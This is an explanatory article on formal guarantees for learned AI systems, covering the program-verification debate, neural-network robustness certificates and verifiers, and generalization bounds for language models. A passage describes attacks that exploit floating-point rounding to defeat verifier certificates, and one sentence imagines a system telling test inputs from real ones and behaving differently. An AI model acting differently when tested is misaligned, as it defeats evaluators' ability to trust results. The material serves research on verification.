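# Formal guarantees about learned AI systems under unverified assumptions

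## What a formal guarantee says and what it leaves open

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a proved statement that the system has some property, given stated assumptions. Researchers have proved, for example, that no small change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it, that a system's error rate stays below some figure, that a controller keeps a vehicle inside a safe region, and that honesty is the winning strategy under a certain training method. Most AI systems today are learned, which means engineers adjust a very large set of numbers until the system does well on examples, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers want guarantees because nobody can simply read off from those numbers what the system will do next. Tests help, but a proof can also cover cases nobody tried, even infinitely many.

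A formal guarantee depends on assumptions, which are conditions that the proof uses but does not establish. For learned systems, these often concern how the system behaves in situations nobody has yet seen, or why it behaves as it does. An assumption is unverified if nobody has checked it for the system in question. Some unverified assumptions could be checked in an afternoon. Others are unobservable, meaning that no evidence available before the system is deployed could confirm them. Computer scientists were already arguing in the 1970s and 1980s about what a theorem is worth when its assumptions lie outside the proof, and most of the positions people now take on AI guarantees have earlier versions in that debate.

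### Validity and soundness

A formal guarantee that rests on an unverified assumption has the form "if A, then the system has property P". Suppose a system that sorts a hospital's incoming letters by urgency made 8 mistakes on 10,000 letters in testing. The guarantee is that if its failure rate in use is no higher than in testing (A), then its failure rate in use is at most 1 in 1,000 (P). The proof is one line of arithmetic, since 8 in 10,000 is 0.8 in 1,000.

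Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The arithmetic makes this argument valid, but whether it is sound depends on next year's letters. A colleague or a computer program that checks the arithmetic can only confirm that P follows from A. The proof passes this check whether or not A is true, so passing is no evidence about whether A is true.

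Someone who accepts the proof and gives A a probability of 0.7 must give P at least 0.7. The theorem supplies this lower bound, and only evidence about A can raise it. Learning the theorem can also lower the probability of A. Suppose that before seeing the proof, a person gave A a probability of 0.7 and gave the combination "A is true and P is false" a probability of 0.1. The proof rules out that combination, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a probability of (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.67. This does not happen with the hospital letters, because the arithmetic is too plain for anyone to have thought the combination possible. It does happen when a theorem is long and its conclusion is startling, and a reader who finds P hard to believe then has a reason to doubt A.

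### Four kinds of vacuity

The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible observations that it forbids. A guarantee is informative if it rules out some outcome that was possible on what people knew before, and vacuous if it rules out nothing of the kind. A vacuous guarantee may have a difficult and entirely correct proof. There are four ways to end up with one:

1. The bound is trivial. "The system fails on at most 100% of letters."
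2. The assumption is never met. "If the letters in use are exactly the test letters over again, the system fails at most once in a thousand."
3. The assumption already contains the conclusion. "If the system is reliable to one failure in a thousand, it fails at most once in a thousand."
4. Every system satisfies the conclusion. "On each letter, the system either fails or does not."

More data or a tighter proof might bring a trivial bound of 100% down to 5%, as has happened with some error bounds for neural networks. A conclusion that every system satisfies can't be improved this way, because it has no number to tighten. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gave the extreme case, in which a specification (the formal statement of what a system must or must not do) is logically equivalent to "true", so a single step of logic proves that any program meets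 it. Other cases are harder to spot. Any behaviour maximises some quantity, so a theorem that an agent acts as if it were maximising some quantity doesn't distinguish that agent from any other, even though it looks substantial.

Almost every useful assumption is strictly false. No computer calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision, and no one has infinite data. A theorem that uses such idealisations should be called vacuous only when nothing close to the assumption holds, or when the theorem gives no bound for cases where the assumption holds approximately.

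Circularity is the hardest of the four to identify, since the premises of any valid argument in some sense already contain the conclusion. The useful test is whether anyone could have evidence for A without already having that much evidence for P. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a similar point about ordinary software in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof that a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails during development, programmers change it to fit the specification or change the specification in response to the failure, and after a few rounds the two are no longer independent. The hospital guarantee is also close to circular, because "it behaves in use as it did in tests" is close to assuming "it seldom fails in use". It avoids circularity because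 someone could support A with separate evidence, for instance by establishing that the testers drew their 10,000 letters at random from the same post room the system will serve.

### Grades of checkability

Assumptions differ considerably in how fully they can be checked. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagined a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether the last airplane has cleared the runway, and can tell a pilot to land, slow down or follow another airplane. One specification, which relates inputs to outputs, is that the program clears an airplane to land only after its own data show that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question that can be answered from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The other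 specification is that the airplanes land safely. Reasoning about the text can't establish this, because it also depends on the sensors, the radio link, the obedience of the pilots, the condition of the airplanes and the absence of airplanes that are not using the system.

McCarthy named the two specifications after a distinction in the philosophy of language between commanding someone to do something (illocutionary) and getting them to do it (perlocutionary). He thought any discussion of programs that act on the world was "doomed to confusion" without a distinction like this. He did not divide the assumptions behind a safe landing any further, but they fall into four grades.

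Anyone with access to the system can confirm some assumptions by inspecting it, such as those about the program's text, the processor's use of 64-bit words, or a neural network's number of layers and parameter values. Other assumptions require sampling. To find out whether the radio link garbles fewer than one instruction in a thousand, engineers can send many instructions and count the garbled ones. The result has a margin of error and holds only for the test conditions.

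Other assumptions can be refuted but never proven. For example, a single false report would refute the assumption that "the sensors never report a clear runway while an airplane is standing on it", but no number of correct reports would prove it. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) opens with Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence, which applies to assumptions of this kind. According to Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the computer scientists John Dobson and Brian Randell held that even the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can "never be proven, only falsified".

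The hardest assumptions are those that nobody can check before deployment. One example is the assumption that pilots will obey the program in a kind of emergency that has not yet occurred. Most of A in the hospital example is another. The testers can inspect where the letters come from and sample this month's post, but A covers the whole period of use. After a year, the hospital will have records and can check A for that year by counting. The grade of an assumption therefore depends on the date, but people rely on the guarantee before those records exist, when they decide whether to switch the system on.

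### The dispute over program verification

Program verification uses formal logic to try to prove that a computer program meets its specification. C. A. R. Hoare, one of its founders, called programming "an exact science" in which one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. He looked forward to predicting a program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". In *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Rapaport (2012) quotes both passages at the start of a bibliography of the controversy they started.

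De Millo and colleagues began their attack on program verification with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They argued that a written proof settles little by itself. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Confidence grows as other mathematicians read a proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the result. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this for program verifications, because they are enormously long and contain no ideas. They describe a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". He knows that his program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is, within what limits it will work, or what happens beyond them. They also argued that because what people want from a program is informal and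 the program is formal, getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no proof can cover.

Readers disagreed about the paper at once. Pomerantz, a business computing manager, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he was grateful to learn why he need not look for proofs of his programs' correctness. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport was less happy. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered a choice between engineering with no verification at all and a fantasy that only naive enthusiasts held, though he concedes that there were quite a few of them. Forty years later, Lipton was still disputing the charge that gives *a polemical overreach* (2019) its title.

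The part of the 1979 argument that depends on people reading proofs has held up poorly. McCarthy pointed out that the verifiers had always expected their proofs to be too long and dull for people to check, so they wanted computers to do it. De Millo and colleagues thought this hopeless and predicted that a computer would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. One has since done so for seL4, the kernel (the innermost part) of an operating system. But their list of what the programmer still does not know after verification remains valid, as does their point about the informal step.

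In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) replaced the social argument with a logical one. He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm with certainty because an algorithm is an abstract structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a physical causal system, which people can know only through experience and therefore with uncertainty. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance through verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer granted that one may reason deductively about the physical machine from premises about how it works, which he called relative verification, but held that the conclusions are only as secure as the premises.

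In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and scolded the editors for printing it. Their main charge was that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed that a proof absolutely guarantees what happens on physical hardware. Fetzer answered in the same pages that Hoare had claimed very nearly that. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people who pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee performance.

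The two sides largely disagree less than their tone suggests. If the ten were right that everyone already knew the limits, then Fetzer's thesis was familiar but true. Ladkin later offered his one-step proof from a specification equivalent to "true" as a refutation of Fetzer, arguing that it shows a real program can be proved correct. The proof does refute the claim that no such proof exists, but the guarantee it gives is empty. Ladkin added that dependability also requires checking that the specification is right.

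Those who replied with more substance disputed the step from "uncertain" to "not worth much". Barwise, a logician, quotes a reply by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the Boolean function it implements is small, and that anyone who thinks it fatal must also think physics impossible. Barwise largely agreed. He thought both sides were prone to the Fallacy of Identification, his name for forgetting that a mathematical model and the thing it models are different. Theorems are about the model, and they apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it, which usually can't be proved. This is normal in applied mathematics, and models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work.

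The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence about exact science. Barwise admitted the slip but replied that restoring the words changed little, because "environment" might mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that proof is impossible under the first meaning, but it is possible under the second, and useful only to the extent that the description fits the surroundings.

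Barwise was much more pessimistic about a different gap, the one between a program computing the intended algorithm and a computer system doing its job among real users. He noted that many faults in finished software arise because the builders failed to foresee a situation or a use, rather than from programming errors. Closing this gap would require a reliable model of the surroundings and the users, including what they believe about the program, and he thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. For learned AI systems this is by far the more serious gap. The chips that run a neural network are about as well understood as any others, but a guarantee about the network's behavior in use rests on many assumptions about what users will feed it and what it will do in response.

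### Theorems under idealised assumptions

The hospital's assumption A is probably not exactly true, and neither are the assumptions of most theorems people use. The usual defence is that they only need to be approximately true. As Barwise put it, if the world is continuous enough and the axioms are close to the facts, the conclusions will be close to the facts too. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes the same defence with examples. The Greeks knew that the Earth was round but built geometry on infinite flat planes. Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes but were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. He adds that programmers routinely make assumptions that everyone knows to be wrong, such as that the hardware never fails or that nobody can break the encryption, and that each of these has to be dealt with somehow, though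 not necessarily by proof.

Paulson, a verification researcher who was among those who wrote against Fetzer in 1989, asked a colleague what remains to test in the seL4 kernel now that its proof is complete. The colleague listed code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, whether the interface is the one people intended, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The best argument for proving theorems under assumptions one cannot prove seems to be that, although doubt about the whole system remains, people can name its possible sources and know where to look when something goes wrong. Some evidence for this comes from CompCert, a largely verified compiler, where researchers who hunted for errors found them in the unverified parts.

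De Millo and colleagues would have rejected the premise about continuity. Bridges and planets may tolerate small changes, but changing a single bit can wreck a program, while quite large changes sometimes have no effect. Paulson, on the opposite side of the dispute, says much the same about testing. He writes that testing a computer system is like test-driving a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. De Millo and colleagues also worried about what they called the Titanic effect, in which people who believe that a system cannot fail remove safeguards they would otherwise have kept. Their one good example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, whose designers wrote that they had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. One example does not show how common the habit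 is, but it does show that a guarantee can do harm by leading people to drop other precautions.

Whether the defence from approximation succeeds depends on how P weakens as A becomes less true, which is easy to calculate for the hospital guarantee. Suppose all the letters in use are somewhat harder than the test letters, so that the failure rate is up to k times what the testers measured. The system then fails at most 0.8k times in a thousand. If k is 2, the figure is 1.6, which is worse than promised but probably tolerable. Now suppose A holds for most letters, but a share ε are of a kind the testers never had, such as letters from a clinic with its own forms, and the system may fail on every one. The bound on the failure rate becomes ε + (1 − ε) × 0.0008. If one letter in a hundred is of the new kind, the system may fail almost 11 times in a thousand. Even one such letter in five thousand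 uses up the margin between 0.8 and 1 failure in a thousand.

Both formulas are continuous, so continuity alone does not settle much. It matters more how steep the formula is and whether anyone has grounds for thinking that ε is small. A theorem that bounds the damage for each degree of error in the assumption is much more useful than one that holds only when A is exactly true. For some assumptions, though, no such bound helps. If the system could tell test letters from real ones and treated them differently, ε might be 1 from the first day of use, and the 10,000 test letters would not have revealed it.

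## Robustness certificates for neural networks

The hospital guarantee depended on next year's letters, which nobody can inspect. Robustness certificates need almost no assumptions of that sort, because they concern what one trained neural network computes on a set of inputs specified in advance. That computation depends on the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which anyone with the file can read.

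The usual example is an image classifier. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a network give a picture a different label, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given picture has no adversarial example nearby. More exactly, for an input x₀ and a distance ε (a share of letters in the hospital example), the certificate guarantees that the network gives x₀'s label to every input whose numbers each lie within ε of the corresponding numbers in x₀. Researchers call this set of inputs the ε-ball, although with distance measured this way it is a box.

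### How a verifier finds a proof

Each neuron in a network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A verifier, which is a program that looks for a proof, writes these operations as constraints. It adds constraints that keep the input inside the ε-ball and one stating that the label changes, which is the opposite of what it is trying to prove. Then it searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they are an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If it rules out every possibility, no adversarial example exists in the ball.

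Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The label is "stop sign" if y is positive and "other" if it is not. At x₀ = (1, 0.5) the neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, so y is 1 and the label is "stop sign".

Now let ε be 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic uses these ranges to bound each value in the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Therefore y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which certifies that y is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

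With ε at 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1, which the ReLU turns into 0 to 1.1. The lower bound on y is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the same method can't rule out a change of label. But no input gives −0.2, because x₁ would have to be 0.7 in the first neuron and 1.3 in the second. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range separately, without using the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

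The proof succeeds once the problem is split into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron passes its value on and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The label is therefore safe at 0.3 too. It is not safe at 0.6, because the input (1, −0.1) gives y = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The verifier would return that input as a counterexample.

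Verifiers for larger networks do much the same. They compute bounds, usually with methods that track shared inputs better than intervals do, and then split on neurons whose sign the bounds don't determine. A verifier that only computes bounds is incomplete, since it sometimes returns "unknown". One that keeps splitting until it has an answer is complete, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

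### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

This approach became well known through networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and either reports that the way is clear or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified flight hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, to replace it. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice for inputs between the simulated ones.

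*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. The verifier adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It lets a ReLU constraint be temporarily false, tries to repair it, and splits into cases only after five repairs of the same neuron. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

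Two of the properties required that a network never report a clear path in certain cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and the verifier proved both on all 42 networks tested. The verifier took about four and a half days of computing to finish checking another property, about distant and slower aircraft, on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, an error the developers planned to fix by retraining. Katz and colleagues tested robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. The network's advice stayed the same around three of the points at every ε tried, up to 0.1, but the other two had adversarial examples at 0.05.

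The same problems are now routine. Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 regular sets. A tool settles a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Three of the 2026 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The table gives the best result on several of the 2026 sets.

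| Network and property | Weights | Free input dimensions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: advice is consistent | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety conditions for control systems, over the whole bounded state space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts: robustness, monotonicity, output range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
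| Image generators: the picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers: robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has many times more weights than either classifier, but only five of its input numbers can vary, so there is less to search. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify because their internal functions are more complicated than ReLUs. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 weights, because the researchers who proposed them cut down the layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. No network in the competition is close to the size of a large language model.

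The scores are also a poor guide to performance on ordinary pictures, since the organisers of some sets removed the easy cases. A better indication comes from a test, with 10,000 pictures per network, of classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to certify. With ε at 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps, one network labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 66.0% were both correctly labelled and certified. For a network of the same design trained for an ε of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for certificates at larger distances therefore still lowers accuracy, and many pictures remain uncertified.

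### Where the arithmetic fails

The proof still assumes that the deployed network computes the function the verifier analysed and that the verifier is correct. Both assumptions seem possible to inspect, yet both have turned out to be false in practice.

Most proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after every step. Katz and colleagues also used floating point in their verifier, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error every few thousand steps but conceded that this did not guarantee soundness.

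Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use rounding error to defeat a robustness certificate. They trained robust classifiers on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. First they darkened a natural image until the verifier could only just certify it, so that a further brightness change of one part in ten million would have lost the certificate. Then they used the verifier to find the image in the ε-ball that came closest to changing the label. Finally they made tiny random changes to that image, keeping it inside the ball, until rounding error changed its label. This produced two images with different labels, although the verifier had ruled out any such pair. They repeated the attack on several PyTorch implementations of the same calculation, on both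 CPUs and graphics cards. Each implementation has its own pattern of rounding errors and needed its own adversarial images.

That attack does not change the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) instead chose the network's weights so that rounding errors made its actual robustness differ from what a complete verifier computed. Jia and Rinard also misled CROWN, an incomplete verifier, once they could choose the weights. Such attacks matter when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

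A designer can choose a network's weights so that its label depends on the order in which a computer does the arithmetic. The common 32-bit floating-point format can't store 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 back. If it then subtracts 16,777,216 it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding it gets 1. The order of operations differs between machines and software, so a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still give a wrong result for the deployed network. Researchers have built classifiers that flip their labels only in a particular deployment environment, and these defeat every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

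How much this matters depends on the margin. In the example with ε at 0.3, y never falls below 0.4, so rounding errors of a few millionths wouldn't change the result. Jia and Rinard had to look for pictures with almost no margin. For a network trained in good faith and pictures nobody has tampered with, a certificate in real arithmetic is probably a good approximation, provided that the verifier reports the margin and it is much larger than the rounding error. The approximation is bad if an attacker chooses the weights, because the attacker can then make the rounding error as large as they like.

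Jia and Rinard proposed two repairs. The first is for the verifier to model rounding, either exactly or by widening its bounds at each step to allow for the worst rounding error. Some tools already did this for simple implementations, but nobody had established how well it would work for faster, less accurate ones. The second is to use quantised networks, which avoid floating-point error by restricting their numbers to a small set of exact values. PyRAT, one of the 2026 tools, came third, and its developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, so accounting for rounding doesn't seem to severely harm performance. Both repairs still require knowing how the deployed system will do its arithmetic.

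The competition's organisers have faced this problem when judging results. In 2026 they checked each counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, one tool returned 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, largely because of a late programming mistake. Another returned 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, returned one. The organisers list no wrong answers for the second-placed tool, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts can miss errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* that most competition problems have no known answer, so a false proof can pass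 unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The competition now includes problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. A better remedy would be for verifiers to output a proof that a small separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

### What the certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same within ε of an input, but not that the label is correct. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" has a valid certificate at every input and for every ε. The accuracy figures above combine certificates with the correct labels, which are known for test pictures. Nobody has supplied the correct label for a new picture from a car's camera, so the same check can't be done there.

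Properties other than robustness can come closer to correctness, but someone has to specify correct behaviour. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the specification, and De Millo and colleagues had said that no proof could cover the informal step of writing one. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other, which would take a further proof about how aircraft move.

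Researchers chose to certify balls of small changes to every pixel largely because these changes are easy to define and attackers can use them. Rain, dirt on the lens and a sign in an unfamiliar style all change a picture by much more than 2/255. One competition network trained on German traffic signs labelled 96% of German test pictures correctly, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, after the researchers had removed the types of sign that Germany lacks. Certificates around the German pictures would not have revealed this drop. An input slightly outside the ball may still be classified correctly if the margin is wide, but a certificate offers no protection for an input far outside it.

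Researchers have tried to define more realistic sets of inputs. One competition problem covers every picture a camera could take as it moves, but it moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and certifies the classifier on everything that network can produce within a given range. The proof is relevant to real slanted handwriting only if the generator imitates it well, which people can test only by sampling. For text, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and certified a tiny classifier on the smallest box containing those lists. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

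In each of these cases, the set of inputs becomes more relevant, but the evidence that it is the right set becomes weaker. The basic certificate avoids this tradeoff because it involves no claim about which inputs will arrive. Its assumptions are facts about a file, apart from those about the arithmetic and bugs in the verifier, which engineers know how to deal with. The certificate is well supported because it is narrow, but someone who wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong next year also needs assumptions about where next year's pictures will come from.

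## Error bounds drawn from samples

Error bounds drawn from samples usually assume that future cases will come from the same source as those already collected. Statisticians call cases i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Under this assumption, a sample with known answers can be used to calculate a limit on how often a system will be wrong on unseen cases. Theorems that derive such limits for trained models are called generalization bounds. They apply to the average error rate rather than to any particular case, and they hold only with a stated probability, because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

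### Bounding every model that training could have chosen

A model's true error is the unknown probability that it gets a new case wrong. For a single model fixed before any data is collected, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the true error exceeds the error on n i.i.d. cases by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

This doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training chose the model for doing well on those same cases. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, someone will almost certainly get nine or more right, and that person will still be right only half the time afterwards. The remedy is to prove a limit that holds for every model training could have chosen. If engineers can write each of these models in K bits, using a code they settled in advance, there are at most 2^K of them. The probability that the sample is misleading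 about at least one is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^K × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes) has a true error at most 0.59 above its training error. Even if the training error is zero, this bound is worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing on a yes-or-no question. At 100,000,000 bits, still small for a modern network, the formula adds 5.9, which makes the bound trivial because no error rate exceeds 1. To reduce the added term to 0.05, the model would have to compress to about 7,200 bits, the size of a paragraph of text.

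The formula treats all K-bit models alike. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let engineers favour some models in advance by spreading a total probability of 1 over them. This is the prior, P. Training then returns a second distribution, Q, and the system draws its weights from Q whenever someone uses it. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most

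√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and it measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one model and P is uniform over 2^K models, KL equals K ln 2, and the resulting bound is almost the same as the earlier one. The bound is tighter when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Q can then be spread over them, which makes KL smaller because the weights don't have to be specified precisely.

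The prior P doesn't have to be true, but the engineers must choose it without looking at the sample. A poor choice makes the bound loose but still valid. Theorems about Bayesian convergence, by contrast, typically assume that the truth is among the hypotheses.

### From handwritten digits to language models

For decades, generalization bounds for neural networks were trivial because they grew with the number of weights. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained nontrivial bounds for small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They searched for a broad Q that made the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible. The resulting bounds on the error rate were roughly 16% to 22%, while the randomised networks misclassified about 3% of test digits.

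Language models raise two further problems. First, the words of a document depend on each other, so they are not independent samples. Second, Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, and a language model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has none. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens results in a loss of 15.62 bits, but the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct token approaches zero.

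Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by counting whole documents as samples, and the second by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss. They also needed a very short description of the model, so they started from random weights that can be regenerated from a seed and trained only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the full network. Only the list and a few settings count towards K.

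For a GPT-2 network with 124 million weights, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 4,450. Random guessing gives it 1 in 50,000. But the model performed much worse than the same network trained normally. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The normally trained network had a bound of 70.76 bits, which is far worse than guessing.

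A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counted tokens instead of documents as data points. It relied on Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. Counting tokens raised n to 9 billion for one dataset and 1.2 trillion for another, so K could be in the billions too. The researchers could then round the weights of existing models, to about 2 bits each for the LLaMA2 models, instead of training specially compressed ones.

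| Network | Unit of sampling | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing | Bound on share of tokens wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained in compressed form | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 849 million weights, trained in compressed form | Document | 12.01 | 15.62 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
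| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, rounded after training | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, rounded after training | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model has a looser bound than the 7-billion one because it takes more bits to store, even though larger LLaMA models generally had a lower training loss. At 2 bits per weight, it takes up about 140 billion bits, for which the formula adds roughly 20 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

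Counting tokens also changed what the theorem covers. It bounds the average loss on next tokens redrawn from the same source for the contexts in the sample. It doesn't cover new contexts, such as a prompt no one has written before. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts have many possible continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few sizes of a single model family.

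### Results from 2025 and 2026

All of these bounds apply to a randomised, compressed or rounded network, but people may want to use the original. Than and Phan (2025) claim a bound for the original in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. They divide the space of possible inputs into 200 regions and count the training images in each. For 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million weights, their best bounds range from about 30% to 46%, compared with test errors of 12% to 30%.

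This theorem seems to be flawed. It adds an amount to the training error that depends on the images and the regions but not on the network, and for most of the 30 networks that amount is 26.5 percentage points. Suppose a network has memorised all 1.28 million training images and gives a wrong answer for every other picture. Its training error is zero, so the theorem puts its true error below 27% with 95% confidence, but its true error is practically 100%. Than and Phan allow the network to depend on the training data and require only i.i.d. data and a bounded loss, so their theorem should cover this network. Either a condition is missing or a step of the proof fails. The problem is most likely in the step that replaces the trained network with a fixed one and averages over the possibilities afterwards, because this loses the dependence on the data that makes generalization hard to prove.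 Until this is fixed, the figures can't count as guarantees.

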